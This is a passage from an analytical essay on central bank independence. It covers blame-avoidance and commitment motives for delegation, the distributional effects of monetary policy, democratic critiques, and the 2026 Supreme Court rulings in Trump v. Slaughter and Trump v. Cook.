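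Walter and Wansleben (2020), in *How central bankers learned to love financialization*, accept much of this history but think it overemphasizes motive. In their view, the Fed was also looking, by trial and error, for a technique that worked in fast-changing financial markets, and no single motive explains its choices over the whole period. *Political Constraints on Monetary Policy During the Great Inflation* covers the same years and uses the Fed's own records to argue that political pressure held policy back during the 1970s, and that disinflation succeeded once the pressure eased.

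The policy also gave the Fed fairly little cover. Home builders, whose customers could no longer afford mortgages, mailed Volcker pieces of lumber in protest, so they evidently knew who was responsible. Within days of the announcement, a Fed official told *The Wall Street Journal* that the bank would not trap itself by following any rule. Krippner's evidence shows that officials valued the cover, but not that they would have chosen another policy without it. Cover and commitment can even support each other, because unions and employers will not believe a promise to bring inflation down unless they expect the central bank to survive the public's anger long enough to keep it.

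### Britain in 1997, and the governments that refused

Labour's decision to free the Bank of England is the standard example of depoliticization, but the record supports more than one reading of it. Ed Balls, an adviser to the incoming chancellor, Gordon Brown, had argued for an independent Bank in a 1992 pamphlet, when Labour was in opposition and not responsible for interest rates. The party's manifesto promised to protect monetary policy from short-term political manipulation. Labour had a reputation for letting inflation rise, and yields on long-term government bonds fell when Brown announced the decision, as the commitment model predicts.

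But Brown also had unpopular rate rises to hand over. In the months before the election, his predecessor, Kenneth Clarke, had rejected the governor's advice to raise interest rates. The newly independent Bank raised them five times by June 1998, from 6.25 to 7.5 percent. However, Brown himself raised the rate by a quarter of a point on the day he announced the Bank's independence. This counts against the blame theory, because a chancellor whose main aim was to avoid blame would have left that rise to the Bank.

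Sebastián Dellepiane-Avellaneda, whose work Buller and Whisker discuss, doubts that avoiding blame explains much and thinks Brown outmaneuvered potential opponents. Labour backbenchers, unions and businesses were likely to press for lower interest rates or more spending, and Brown could now tell them that the decision was not his. Fernández-Albertos notes the paradox that, on this account, giving up one power left the government freer to pursue its other economic aims.

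Conservative prime ministers twice turned down delegation despite its apparent benefits. Thatcher rejected Nigel Lawson's 1988 proposal, and John Major rejected Norman Lamont's 1992 proposal. A common explanation is that they feared what high interest rates would do to homeowners who voted Conservative. Buller and Whisker point out that this cannot be the full explanation, because Britain gave up control of interest rates anyway when it joined the Exchange Rate Mechanism. Their archival research and interviews suggest that both prime ministers, often with the tacit support of Treasury officials, did not trust the Bank to run monetary policy well. This limits the blame theory, because a government that expects voters to hold it responsible for mortgage rates whatever the law says would expect to be blamed even after giving up control.

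### Copying a respectable institution

Kathleen McNamara doubts that most governments calculated as carefully as either theory implies. In *Rational Fictions* (2002), she argues that central bank independence spread because it looked legitimate. Governments in economic difficulty copied an institution that investors and other governments respected, whether or not it suited their economies.

Other countries admired the Bundesbank's record, but copying its statute can fail to reproduce that record because a parliament can't also copy Germany's unions. Fernández-Albertos cites research which finds that Germany's stability owed more to the way the bank worked together with the country's system of wage bargaining. A few large unions negotiated for much of the workforce, so each knew that an excessive settlement would lead the bank to raise interest rates. Where thousands of firms bargain separately,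 none of them has much reason to consider how the central bank will respond.

McNamara's argument explains why countries with such different economies passed such similar laws, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker. Covadonga Meseguer, whose studies Fernández-Albertos reviews, tested several mechanisms by which a policy might spread from country to country. The mechanisms helped explain privatization and the opening of trade, but none accounted for independent central banks. That result is a problem for McNamara's argument and equally for economists who think that governments simply learned from the success of others.

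### How to tell blame from commitment

Ministers seldom write down that they want to shift blame, so researchers have to infer the motive from what they do. Some of the obvious evidence doesn't distinguish between the two theories. A fall in bond yields after an announcement is consistent with both, because the ministers in Burnham's account also want credibility. A government that keeps the power to set the target may want to retain control, or it may just be following the economists who recommend instrument independence without goal independence.

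The range of decisions that governments delegate is more informative about their motives. Commitment matters when people such as wage bargainers and investors must act on a forecast of what the government will do. Avoiding blame is a reason to delegate any unpopular decision. In 1988 the US Congress created a commission to choose military bases for closure, and kept only the power to reject the whole list. Members wanted the savings but did not want to vote to close a base in their own district, and there were no investors to reassure. Gilardi's finding that utility regulators are more independent than food safety regulators, however, points toward commitment, since food scandals embarrass ministers at least as much as electricity prices do.

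How ministers behave after a painful decision also helps to distinguish the two motives. A finance minister who wants people to expect low inflation has good reason to defend the central bank when it raises rates, because an attack would suggest that the arrangement may not last. A minister who wanted to avoid blame has good reason to join in the complaints.

Australia's finance minister, the treasurer, can ask the cabinet to overrule the Reserve Bank, but must then state that the government "accepts responsibility" for the policy and put both sides' arguments before parliament. Morris (2025), in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, reports that no government has ever used the power, and that the only treasurer said to have threatened to use it over interest rates, Paul Keating, wanted them to go up. In 2023 a Labor government tried to abolish the power and failed.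 Australia had kept inflation low for most of the previous thirty years with the power in place, so abolishing it would have added little to the bank's credibility, but later treasurers would no longer have had to explain why they hadn't used it. This at most suggests that the government wanted to avoid responsibility for interest rates, since an outside review of the bank had recommended the change and the government may just have been following advice.

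Most decisions to delegate probably have mixed motives. A bad motive also would not make an institution bad, since a government might create an excellent central bank for cowardly reasons. The critics therefore need their other claim, about what central bankers decide.

### How much a mandate leaves open

In *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (2020), van 't Klooster argues that most mandates are too vague to support central bankers' usual claim that the law has already set the goal, leaving them no political choices to make. Japan's law tells its central bank to aim at price stability and thereby contribute to "the sound development of the national economy". The European Central Bank must put price stability first and then support the general economic policies of the European Union, whose treaty objectives include peace, sustainable development, and cultural and linguistic diversity.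 The bank has to decide for itself how those objectives should affect interest rates.

Even with a precise inflation target, a central bank must still make the hardest decision, which is how quickly to bring inflation back to it. Interest rates work slowly and imprecisely, so central banks do not try to hit their targets every month, and a faster return means more unemployment. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. It accepted the overshoot, and its governor said that the alternative would have put 250,000 more people out of work. The German Bundesbank had made the opposite choice after reunification, when it refused to let inflation rise, and a deep recession followed. The British case is stronger evidence because the Treasury defines the Bank of England's target more exactly than almost any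 other government does, yet it still left the Bank to decide how many jobs a percentage point of inflation was worth.

These choices became larger after the financial crisis of 2008, when central banks began to buy assets on a huge scale and had to decide whose to buy. Van 't Klooster notes that the ECB came to finance oil and gas companies, car manufacturers and low-cost airlines, and that the Bank of Japan became a major investor in the country's stock market. The banks' mandates hardly changed. In the later *Central Banks*, van 't Klooster disputes the claim, common among central bankers, that their operations are neutral toward the rest of the economy. For instance, buying existing corporate bonds in proportion to the market favors firms large enough to issue bonds over those that borrow from a bank.

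Van 't Klooster still does not think that political choices must stay with elected politicians. The economist Paul Samuelson told Congress in 1964 that a central bank answerable only to its own discretion could have no place in American life. Van 't Klooster replies that this principle, applied consistently, would also rule out independent competition authorities and environmental commissions, and that there are too few elected officials to make every decision that involves a value judgment. Instead, a government should weigh the control over the economy it loses by delegating against the possibility that delegation will improve monetary policy enough to help it achieve its wider aims. Before 2008, better policy could plausibly justify the loss of control. Since then the loss has grown, and central bankers have no special competence in many of their new tasks. Van 't Klooster therefore argues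 that independent central banks should be reformed rather than abolished.

### Who gains and who loses

Interest rates affect people through several channels at once, and the same household can gain through one and lose through another.

| When interest rates fall | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Firms hire more | People who would otherwise be out of work | Few directly |
| Interest payments fall | Borrowers whose rate can change | Savers with money on deposit |
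| Asset prices rise | Owners of houses, shares and long-term bonds | People hoping to buy them |
| Prices later rise faster than expected | Borrowers at fixed rates, including governments | Holders of cash and bonds, people on fixed pensions |

The effects on jobs can be large. Christina and David Romer estimated in 2004 that when the Fed raises its rate by one percentage point, industrial production falls by 4.3 percent over two years. Prices hardly move in that time but eventually end up 6 percent lower than they would have been. Other methods had produced much smaller estimates of the effect on output. Olivier Coibion compared the two sets of results in 2012 and found that the Romers' estimate depended heavily on the Volcker years and that the true effect was most likely in between.

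The Bank of England raised its rate from 0.1 percent in December 2021 to 5.25 percent in August 2023. A household with a £200,000 mortgage and 25 years left on it had to pay about £320 more each month if its interest rate went from 2 to 5 percent. A saver with £50,000 on deposit would have received an extra £1,500 a year if the account's interest rate had risen by the same three points.

A central bank makes asset purchases by creating new reserves and buying bonds with them, which pushes up bond prices and lowers long-term interest rates. Investors who sold their bonds then buy shares and property, so those prices rise too. Fed economists Eric Engen, Thomas Laubach and David Reifschneider estimated in 2015 that the Fed's purchases and its guidance about future rates had lowered American unemployment by about one and a quarter percentage points when their effect was greatest. The Bank of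 England calculated in 2012 that its purchases had raised households' financial wealth by just over £600 billion, and that the richest 5 percent of households held 40 percent of these assets.

Whether this made Britain more unequal depends on the measure. In a 2018 Bank of England paper, Philip Bunn, Alice Pugh and Chris Yeates estimated that looser policy after 2008 had added about £3,000 to the wealth of the poorest tenth of households and £350,000 to that of the richest tenth. They also found that standard measures of inequality had hardly changed, because the percentage gains were similar. If one family has £10,000, another has £1 million, and both gain 20 percent, the second still has a hundred times as much as the first, but the gap between them grows by £198,000. Both ways of comparing them are correct, but central bankers usually cite the ratio and their critics usually cite the gap.

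Economists have not settled whether looser monetary policy raises or lowers income inequality. In *Innocent Bystanders?* (2017), Coibion and colleagues found that higher interest rates increased income and consumption inequality among American households. Michele Lenza and Jiri Slacalek reached a consistent result for the euro area, where bond purchases slightly reduced income inequality because many of the people who found work were poor. The reduction was less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 100, and wealth inequality barely changed.

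In *Monetary Policy and Inequality* (2023), Asger Lau Andersen and colleagues found the opposite, using tax records for Denmark's whole population from 1987 to 2014. Denmark ties its currency to the euro, and before that tied it to the German mark, so its interest rates often change for reasons unrelated to the Danish economy, which makes their effects easier to isolate. A cut of one percentage point raised disposable income over two years by less than 0.5 percent at the bottom of the income scale, about 1.5 percent in the middle and more than 5 percent for the top 1 percent, who had more debt and owned more shares. In Sweden, Niklas Amberg and colleagues found that a rate cut helped both ends of the scale more than the middle, the poor through wages and the rich through capital income.

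These results do not support the critics' strongest claims. Morris, for example, writes that setting interest rates redistributes wealth from labor to capital. Raising rates does reduce employment and hold down wages, but it also lowers the price of shares, bonds and houses, which hurts the owners of capital. There is also no good evidence that monetary policy caused much of the rise in inequality since the 1980s. In its 2021 annual report, the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, attributed the rise mainly to structural forces outside central banks' reach.

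A rate rise can have a small net effect on inequality and still have large effects on particular people. If it costs one poor family its income and gives another a similar sum in interest, measured inequality does not change. The family that lost its income may still want to know who made the decision and how to vote against it.

### Compensation, and what inflation does

Clément Fontan, François Claveau and Peter Dietsch, in *Central Banking and Inequalities* (2016), examined how central bankers respond to concerns about inequality. A common response is that any increase in inequality is an unintended and temporary side effect of a policy that benefits everyone. The paper tests this defense against the ethical doctrine of double effect, under which a foreseen but unintended harm can be permissible if the good is large enough and there is no less harmful way to achieve it. Fontan, Claveau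 and Dietsch think the defense fails the last condition, because central banks have seldom looked seriously for other ways to stimulate the economy. One option economists have discussed is giving newly created money directly to citizens, which would raise spending without first raising asset prices. Fontan and his colleagues conclude that central banks should take inequality into account, and they reject the usual reasons for keeping it out of the mandate.

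The main reply is that governments have better tools for this. Parliament can tax capital gains, raise benefits for the unemployed, and direct help to the people who lost, while the central bank has one interest rate for everybody. Keeping rates higher to stop house prices from rising would put some people out of work to prevent others from getting richer. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed during the crisis, made a similar argument in 2015, and added that central banks could do less if legislatures did more to support the recovery.

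This reply is persuasive about which tool to use, but people who lose from monetary policy are compensated only if a government uses it. The Bank of England bought £375 billion of assets between 2009 and 2012, while the government that took office in 2010 was cutting benefits for people of working age. The euro area has one central bank but no common treasury with the tax revenue to compensate losers across borders. Monetary policy can also make compensation harder. Van 't Klooster observes that high interest rates raise the cost of government borrowing and can rule out new spending.

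Defenders of central banks also point out that inflation redistributes too. Matthias Doepke and Martin Schneider showed in 2006 that in the United States the main losers from moderate inflation would be rich, old households, which own most of the bonds, and the main winners would be young, middle-class families with fixed-rate mortgages. *Who Bears the Costs of Inflation?*, by Filippo Pallotti and colleagues, found something similar in the euro area during the price surge of 2021 and 2022. The average household's loss ranged from about 3 percent of its income in France to 8 percent in Germany. Retired people lost up to 14 percent, while roughly half of those aged 25 to 44 came out ahead. The paper also found that emergency government support was critical in protecting the most vulnerable households, which supports the case for fiscal compensation.

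So a central bank that left interest rates alone to protect borrowers would hurt pensioners instead. This is a good reason to doubt that low rates always help the poor. If anything, it also strengthens the democratic complaint about delegation, because raising rates and leaving them alone both take from some people and give to others, and expertise can't determine who ought to lose even when it can predict who will.

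### Returning the question to the legislature

In *Our Money*, Leah Downey argues against central bank independence on the grounds that a legislature keeps its authority over a policy only by exercising it. A legal power that a legislature never uses tends to disappear, because members stop learning about the subject and voters stop expecting them to have a view. Downey proposes iterative governance, in which experts would still carry out monetary policy but elected representatives would regularly revisit who may create money and on what terms. According to van 't Klooster, at least 78 national constitutions now mention the central bank. Where they also protect its independence, a simple majority cannot undo that independence.

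A legislature could review the central bank's terms every five years without bringing back the inflation bias, as it might if it could reopen them whenever it liked. Rogoff's point about legislative delay applies here too, because if changes took effect only after existing wage contracts had expired, there would be no opportunity for surprise inflation. Canada's government and central bank have renewed their agreement on the inflation target roughly every five years since the 1990s without losing control of inflation for long. This shows that regular review is compatible with low inflation, but not that a legislature would do it well, since the central bank's agreement is with the finance minister and not parliament. Parliaments already hold hearings with central bankers and often get little out of them, though Downey could fairly answer that members have no reason to prepare for a hearing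 at which they decide nothing.

Morris would keep more of the present system and reduce the harm it does. Morris argues that Australia should retain its override because choices with such large distributional effects fail Tucker's test for what unelected officials may decide. Morris also wants to give governments other ways to control inflation. One is compulsory saving, which Keynes proposed in 1940. In a boom, the state would hold back part of people's pay and return it later, so that spending fell without anyone losing a job. Another is a public job for anyone who wants one, which would limit the damage when the central bank raised rates. Both would take far more administrative work than changing an interest rate, and a government facing an election soon might be slow to start withholding pay.

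The critics' remedies partly conflict. Dietsch and colleagues want central banks to consider inequality, while Downey wants legislatures to take back decisions of that type. A central bank with a duty to limit inequality would have to decide how much is too much and weigh it against jobs and prices. Unelected officials would then make more of the choices that critics say belong to voters, unless the legislature settled those questions in advance.

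### When depoliticization serves democracy

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that taking a decision away from politicians does not always take it away from the people. *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) begins with decisions that elected politicians are badly placed to make in the public interest. If the governing party draws electoral districts, it will draw them to suit itself, and voters will have less control over who governs them. An independent commission removes the decision from politics and makes elections more democratic. In criminal sentencing, one shocking crime can produce an outcry for harsher penalties that politicians dare not resist, even if most citizens, on reflection, would prefer a consistent policy.

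These examples rest on a view of democracy in which the people have two roles. As authors, they elect a government and so indirectly choose its policies. As editors, they can challenge particular decisions and have them reconsidered if they do not serve interests that citizens share. Elections give people the first role but do little for the second, because a majority can outvote a minority every time. Independent commissions, courts and ombudsmen can therefore add to popular control. Pettit's argument also explains why a government's wish to escape blame does not settle whether delegation is bad for voters. The public is better off when a minister loses the power to draw districts, even if the minister is relieved to lose it.

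A government that controls interest rates can arrange a boom before an election and leave the harm until afterward. This gives it an unfair advantage over its opponents, as control of electoral districts would, and is a good democratic reason to take the timing of rate changes away from the government. But people agree widely on what a fair electoral map looks like and much less on how many jobs to risk for lower inflation, so a central bank has no shared standard to apply to that question. Residents can also object to a proposed boundary at a public inquiry, and the boundary commission may redraw the map, but someone who loses a job after a rate rise has no similar way to get the decision reconsidered.

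## The case for control by the elected executive

Advocates of executive control want the elected head of government to answer for everything officials do in carrying out the law, and therefore to be able to dismiss those officials. In their view, someone who loses a job after a rate rise should at least know which elected politician to blame. When commissioners with secure jobs make a bad decision, voters can't remove them, and the politicians voters can remove will truthfully say that the decision wasn't theirs. Ministers who delegate to avoid blame rely on that excuse, which they would lose if the head of government could fire the commissioners.

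Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument in 1788, when Americans were debating whether to have a single president. He wrote that an executive of several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because its members accuse one another and the public can't tell who is right. A year later James Madison described a "chain of dependence", in which officials of every grade depend on the president and the president depends on the public. Both passages support the reasoning in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which made this view of accountability a constitutional rule for most American regulators.

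### The rule of 1935

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition. The law let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt's one-line letter gave no such cause. Humphrey died soon afterward, and the executor of his estate sued for the unpaid salary.

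The executor had to overcome an earlier case, *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court had held that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, even though a statute required it. In *Humphrey's Executor* the justices unanimously limited that rule to purely executive officials. FTC commissioners were different, they reasoned, because they filled in the details of a standard that Congress had set and judged whether companies had met it. The Court called this work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and concluded that the FTC exercised no part of the executive power. It added that people who hold office at someone else's pleasure can't be relied on to act against that person's will. Congress could therefore protect the commissioners from being fired at will, and it later created many more agencies on the same model.

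### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The only reason he gave them was that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's removal 6–3 and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, started from the clause of the Constitution that vests "the executive Power" in a president. One person can't carry out every law, so Congress creates offices to help. On Roberts's account, the people in those offices use only the president's power. If they could defy the president and keep their jobs, they would control a power that the Constitution gave to one person, and the president could not fairly answer for the results. Roberts found confirmation in 1789, when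 the first Congress set up the first departments and worded the statutes on the assumption that the president could already remove department heads.

The remaining question was whether the FTC uses executive power. It enforces about 80 statutes, writes rules that bind companies, judges alleged violations itself, and sues for penalties and refunds. In 2025 one of its lawsuits ended in a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. Roberts classed all these activities as executive and noted that the Court had conceded in 1988 that the FTC had some executive power even in 1935.

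Roberts also argued on democratic grounds that when officials use power badly, the people should "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". In the majority's view, independent regulators are still subject to politics. Commissioners who are safe from the president tend to pay more attention to Congress, so protecting them shifts influence from the president to legislators. Roberts cited a 2001 article on this point by Elena Kagan, who now sits on the Court and joined the dissent.

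Clear responsibility is an advantage, but voters have limited means of using it. A president in a second term can't run again, and a vote for president also covers war, taxes and much else, so few people will choose a candidate because of a merger decision. Dismissal at will also provides only part of what Bovens means by accountability, because it imposes a consequence without requiring anyone to explain or justify anything first. Slaughter, for example, had no conduct to defend because the president had not complained of any.

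Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately to warn of a danger in the result. Congress had given these agencies power to make binding rules, decide cases and enforce the law, and the president now controls all of it. Gorsuch suggested that a company out of favor with the White House might survive an investigation by the broadcasting regulator, but not if it also faced a hostile FTC rule and prosecution for a new offense created by the securities regulator. He doubted that Congress would have delegated so much if it had expected this. Congress will also find the powers harder to take back than to give away, because a simple majority can pass a delegation that the president welcomes, but a president will probably veto its repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Gorsuch wants the courts to enforce stricter limits on what Congress may delegate to anyone.

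### The dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the Constitution leaves the rules for removing officials to Congress and to the presidents who sign its laws. The text mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. A president can appoint senior officials only with the Senate's consent, and only to offices that Congress has created, so Sotomayor thought it unlikely that the Constitution also gave the president unlimited power to remove them without saying so. The clause that tells the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" imposes a duty, and those laws include the one that protects FTC commissioners.

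Sotomayor also read the events of 1789 more narrowly. The House was debating whether a president needed the Senate's agreement to remove a department head, and no version of the bill dealt with whether Congress could limit the grounds for removal. Roberts replied that the two questions are the same, because if the Constitution itself gives the president this power, Congress cannot restrict it, just as it cannot restrict pardons. But members could have agreed that a president may remove officials when the law doesn't address removal, without agreeing on whether Congress may limit that power. Sotomayor cited scholars, some of them broadly sympathetic to the majority, who conclude that the first Congress did not settle that question.

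The two sides also disagreed about what early institutions show. In 1790 Congress put the chief justice and the vice president, whom no president can fire, on a five-member commission that managed the national debt. Sotomayor took this as evidence that the founders accepted some independence within the executive branch. Roberts answered that the other three members were cabinet secretaries, and that the president could have taken the chief justice and the vice president off the commission without removing them from their main jobs. Sotomayor found no sign that a president ever did so.

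Later practice favors the dissent more clearly. Congress gave members of the Interstate Commerce Commission for-cause protection in 1887, and presidents of both parties signed similar laws for well over a century. Sotomayor argued that courts should respect a settlement that old. The majority answered that in 1983 the Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions, even though Congress had written it into law nearly 300 times. Sotomayor replied that the legislative veto broke explicit rules about how Congress passes laws, whereas no clause gives the president an unrestricted power of removal. She added that if the FTC had acquired too much power since 1935, the Court could have taken away the extra powers and left the commissioners' protection alone.

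The dissent has the stronger historical argument, because the majority's depends on the founders having settled a question that they kept debating for decades. The arguments about democracy are more evenly matched. Voters elected the Congresses and presidents that made these agencies independent, so keeping them independent also respects an electoral choice. But many of those voters are dead, and the majority would let the winner of the most recent election change course.

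### Why the Court treated the Fed differently

On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled against the president, five to four, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The case began in August 2025, when the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038, of mortgage fraud. Trump, who had been demanding lower interest rates, called on Cook to resign and within days announced that he was firing her. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook denied the accusation and sued. A lower court ordered that she stay in office during the lawsuit, and the administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

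Roberts again wrote for the majority and relied on history. During the Revolutionary War the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. To restore confidence, Roberts wrote, Congress had to "tie its own hands" and put the power to create money elsewhere. This is the commitment argument that Kydland and Prescott made two centuries later. Congress chartered a bank whose directors answered to private stockholders. The First Bank of the United States, founded in 1791, and the Second, founded in 1816, were independent in a similar way. The majority held that the Fed continues this tradition and that its governors' protection from removal is therefore constitutional.

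The Federal Reserve Act allows a president to remove a governor "for cause" but does not define the phrase. The administration argued that courts could not review a president's finding of cause, and that even if they could, the bar was very low, while Cook argued that it was very high. The Supreme Court rejected both positions and set what it called "a substantial threshold". Whether misconduct meets this threshold depends at least partly on how serious it is and how closely it relates to the governor's official duties. The main issue is whether the misconduct makes the governor unfit for office, or is only an excuse to appoint someone "more congenial". If any past mistake were enough, governors would vote on interest rates knowing that a president could use one to remove them.

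Cook won on a narrower, procedural ground. Officials with a fixed term and for-cause protection have a right to notice and a chance to respond before they lose their jobs. At a minimum, the president must explain the evidence, give the official some way to answer it and set a deadline for the answer. A full trial is unnecessary, and the official's argument may be brief and the proof informal. The Court did not decide whether the accusation was true, or whether mortgage fraud in 2021, before Cook joined the Fed, would be enough cause to remove her. It also did not rule on her claim that the Constitution itself guaranteed a hearing. The ruling determined only who would hold the seat while the lawsuit continued.

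This procedure comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than Slaughter's dismissal did, because the official hears a charge and can answer it. But it deals with misconduct, so a governor does not have to explain a vote for high interest rates to the president.

### Is the exception principled?

Roberts's use of history is consistent up to a point, because a judge who relies on what the first Congress did about department heads in 1789 has reason to respect the bank it chartered in 1791. But the old banks resemble the Fed only loosely. Stockholders chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors, and the president appointed the other five and could remove them. The president appoints all seven Fed governors, so their closest equivalents in 1816 are those five directors, who had no protection from removal. The majority replied that what matters is the underlying principle, that politicians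 should not interfere in monetary policy. In *Slaughter*, however, it gave no such weight to Congress's wish to keep politicians out of trade regulation.

The Fed's powers over commercial banks are even harder to fit into the exception. The First and Second Banks could put pressure on other banks by demanding payment for those banks' notes, but unlike the Fed, they could not regulate or fine them. In 2011 the Fed capped the fees that large banks collect from shops on debit-card payments, and from 2018 to 2025 it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond a set size. Roberts called these kinds of power executive when the FTC held them.

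A narrower exception would cover only monetary policy, in which the Fed mostly lends, buys and sells, and gives few orders. Trump's executive order of February 2025 took this approach. It required independent agencies, including the Fed in its supervision of banks, to submit their major rules for White House review, but it exempted monetary policy. The power of removal is harder to divide, because the same governors supervise banks and set monetary policy. A president who fired a governor over bank regulation would also remove a vote on interest rates. Congress could solve this by giving bank supervision to another body.

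The commitment argument also does not explain where the Court drew its line. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission sets charges for interstate power lines and gas pipelines, where investors need a credible promise as much as wage bargainers do. Its members had the same protection from removal as FTC commissioners, but they cannot cite an 18th-century bank as a precedent.

The votes also suggest that few of the justices thought the two rulings followed from a single theory. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both. Clarence Thomas declined to join the part of *Slaughter* that left the Fed's status open. The *Cook* majority called the Fed a "special arrangement sanctioned by history", a phrase from an earlier opinion by Samuel Alito, who nonetheless dissented. When the Court first signaled an exception for the Fed in a 2025 interim order, Kagan objected that the Fed's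 independence rested on the same foundations as that of the other agencies, chiefly *Humphrey's Executor*.

The exception is therefore easier to defend as good policy than as a consequence of *Slaughter*. If everyone who uses executive power must answer to the president, so must the people who regulate banks. If Congress may protect them because their institution also does work that politicians would be tempted to abuse, then for the same reason it could protect several of the agencies that lost their protection.

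### The second attempt to remove Cook

The Court had noted that Trump could try again to remove Cook if she received proper notice and a chance to respond, and in August 2026 he told her that he was considering a new attempt. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that a White House memo of October 9 set up a committee of inquiry and said that Cook "shall" attend a hearing on November 5. The members were Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, Trump's choice for labor secretary.

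Cook's lawyers called the panel "demonstrably biased" and said that Cook would be at meetings in Europe on the day chosen for the hearing (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*). The White House moved the hearing to December 14. Both sides then asked the judge to pause the lawsuit until after the hearing, with an update due in early January (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook*).

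In mid-November Cook refused to attend. Her lawyer wrote that the panel seemed to be a front for a decision already made and that Cook had a duty to the Fed not to take part, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026) reported that she would consider appearing if the White House changed the panel's membership and gave her time to study the evidence. Officials had already warned that the panel could meet without Cook and "draw adverse inferences" from her absence.

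The minimum requirements that the Court listed do not include an impartial panel, so the hearing may protect Cook very little. The later court review matters more, because judges can then decide whether the charge meets the substantial threshold. Presidents can also press the Fed without removing anyone. Earlier in 2026 the Justice Department tried to investigate Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, over testimony about a building renovation. Rugaber notes that a judge threw out the subpoenas and that the case was later dropped.

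The midterm elections of November 3 made removing Fed governors less useful to the president, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress (Viviani 2026, *Democrats win House and Senate*) and the Senate must approve every governor. The new Senate, which meets in January 2027, will probably block any nominee it considers too close to the administration, according to *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now* (Irwin 2026). Elizabeth Warren, who has called the new Fed chair, Kevin Warsh, a "sock puppet" of the administration, is due to chair the committee that examines nominees.

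Four of the seven governors, including Cook and Powell, are holdovers from the Biden years, so replacing one of them could change the majority on the board. Firing Cook without replacing her would only leave her seat empty. An empty seat was no obstacle at the FTC, because the two remaining commissioners were Republicans. Irwin adds that Powell and two other holdovers, Michael Barr and Philip Jefferson, may now feel freer to leave early, since they can expect the Senate to reject successors who would not respect the Fed's independence. Voters therefore have some influence over the Fed through the Senate, which is left out of an account in which officials answer to the public only through the president.

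### How far the argument is American

Sotomayor pointed out that the English Parliament often restricted the Crown's ability to remove even senior officials. The British Parliament still decides, one body at a time, how much control ministers keep. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Bank can remove a governor, with the chancellor's consent, for reasons such as bankruptcy, long absence or unfitness. A chancellor who dislikes the level of interest rates therefore can't fire the governor over it.

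Yet British ministers have powers over monetary policy that no American president has. The Treasury sets the inflation target and, in extreme economic circumstances, can also give the Bank instructions on interest rates. Such an order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. No government has used this power. If one did, the public would know whom to blame, and the governor's job still wouldn't depend on pleasing the chancellor.

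The constitutional part of Roberts's argument does not apply in Britain, where voters do not elect the head of government directly and no court can strike down an act of Parliament for protecting an official from dismissal. Ministers also have less need than presidents to be able to dismiss officials, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually change a regulator's statute. The democratic part of his argument applies anywhere, including Britain, where voters also want to know who is responsible.

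British ministers can sometimes get what they want from regulators without using formal powers. In January 2025 the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, Marcus Bokkerink, stepped down under pressure from a government that wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. His interim replacement was a former head of Amazon's British business.

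## The case for independence under strict conditions

British ministers can ease out an awkward regulator and American presidents can now fire one, but neither practice settles which bodies should be independent. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England who spent thirty years there, tries to answer that question in *Unelected Power* (2018). He argues that a body's protection from politics usually reflects the bargaining power of the people who negotiated it, and seldom any principle. He wants legislatures to grant independence only under strict conditions, and to take back decisions that do not meet them.

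Tucker also uses "independent" more strictly than most people. For him, an agency is independent only if its officials have secure jobs, control over their policy instruments, and a budget that politicians do not renew every year. By this definition the Federal Reserve is independent, but the Federal Trade Commission was not, even when its commissioners had protection from removal, because Congress votes on its budget annually. Britain's utility regulators qualify.

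### Why a commitment problem is not enough

Tucker rejects governments' frequent argument that expertise justifies independent bodies, because experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to a minister. He considers credible commitment a better reason, and accepts that politicians who set interest rates will tend to produce too much inflation. But in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he points out that commitment problems occur in every part of government. If they were enough to justify delegation, legislatures could hand over almost everything, including the tax code, as Blinder proposed. Tucker thinks citizens know instinctively that this would be wrong, because they do not want unelected officials making big choices about distribution or basic values.

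He also has a practical worry that anger at a central bank's failures, which every institution has, may turn into distrust of government in general. When an elected government fails, voters can replace it and keep their faith in the system, but they cannot vote out a central banker. Courts cannot solve this problem. They can stop officials from exceeding their legal powers, but voters may still have had no part in a lawful decision.

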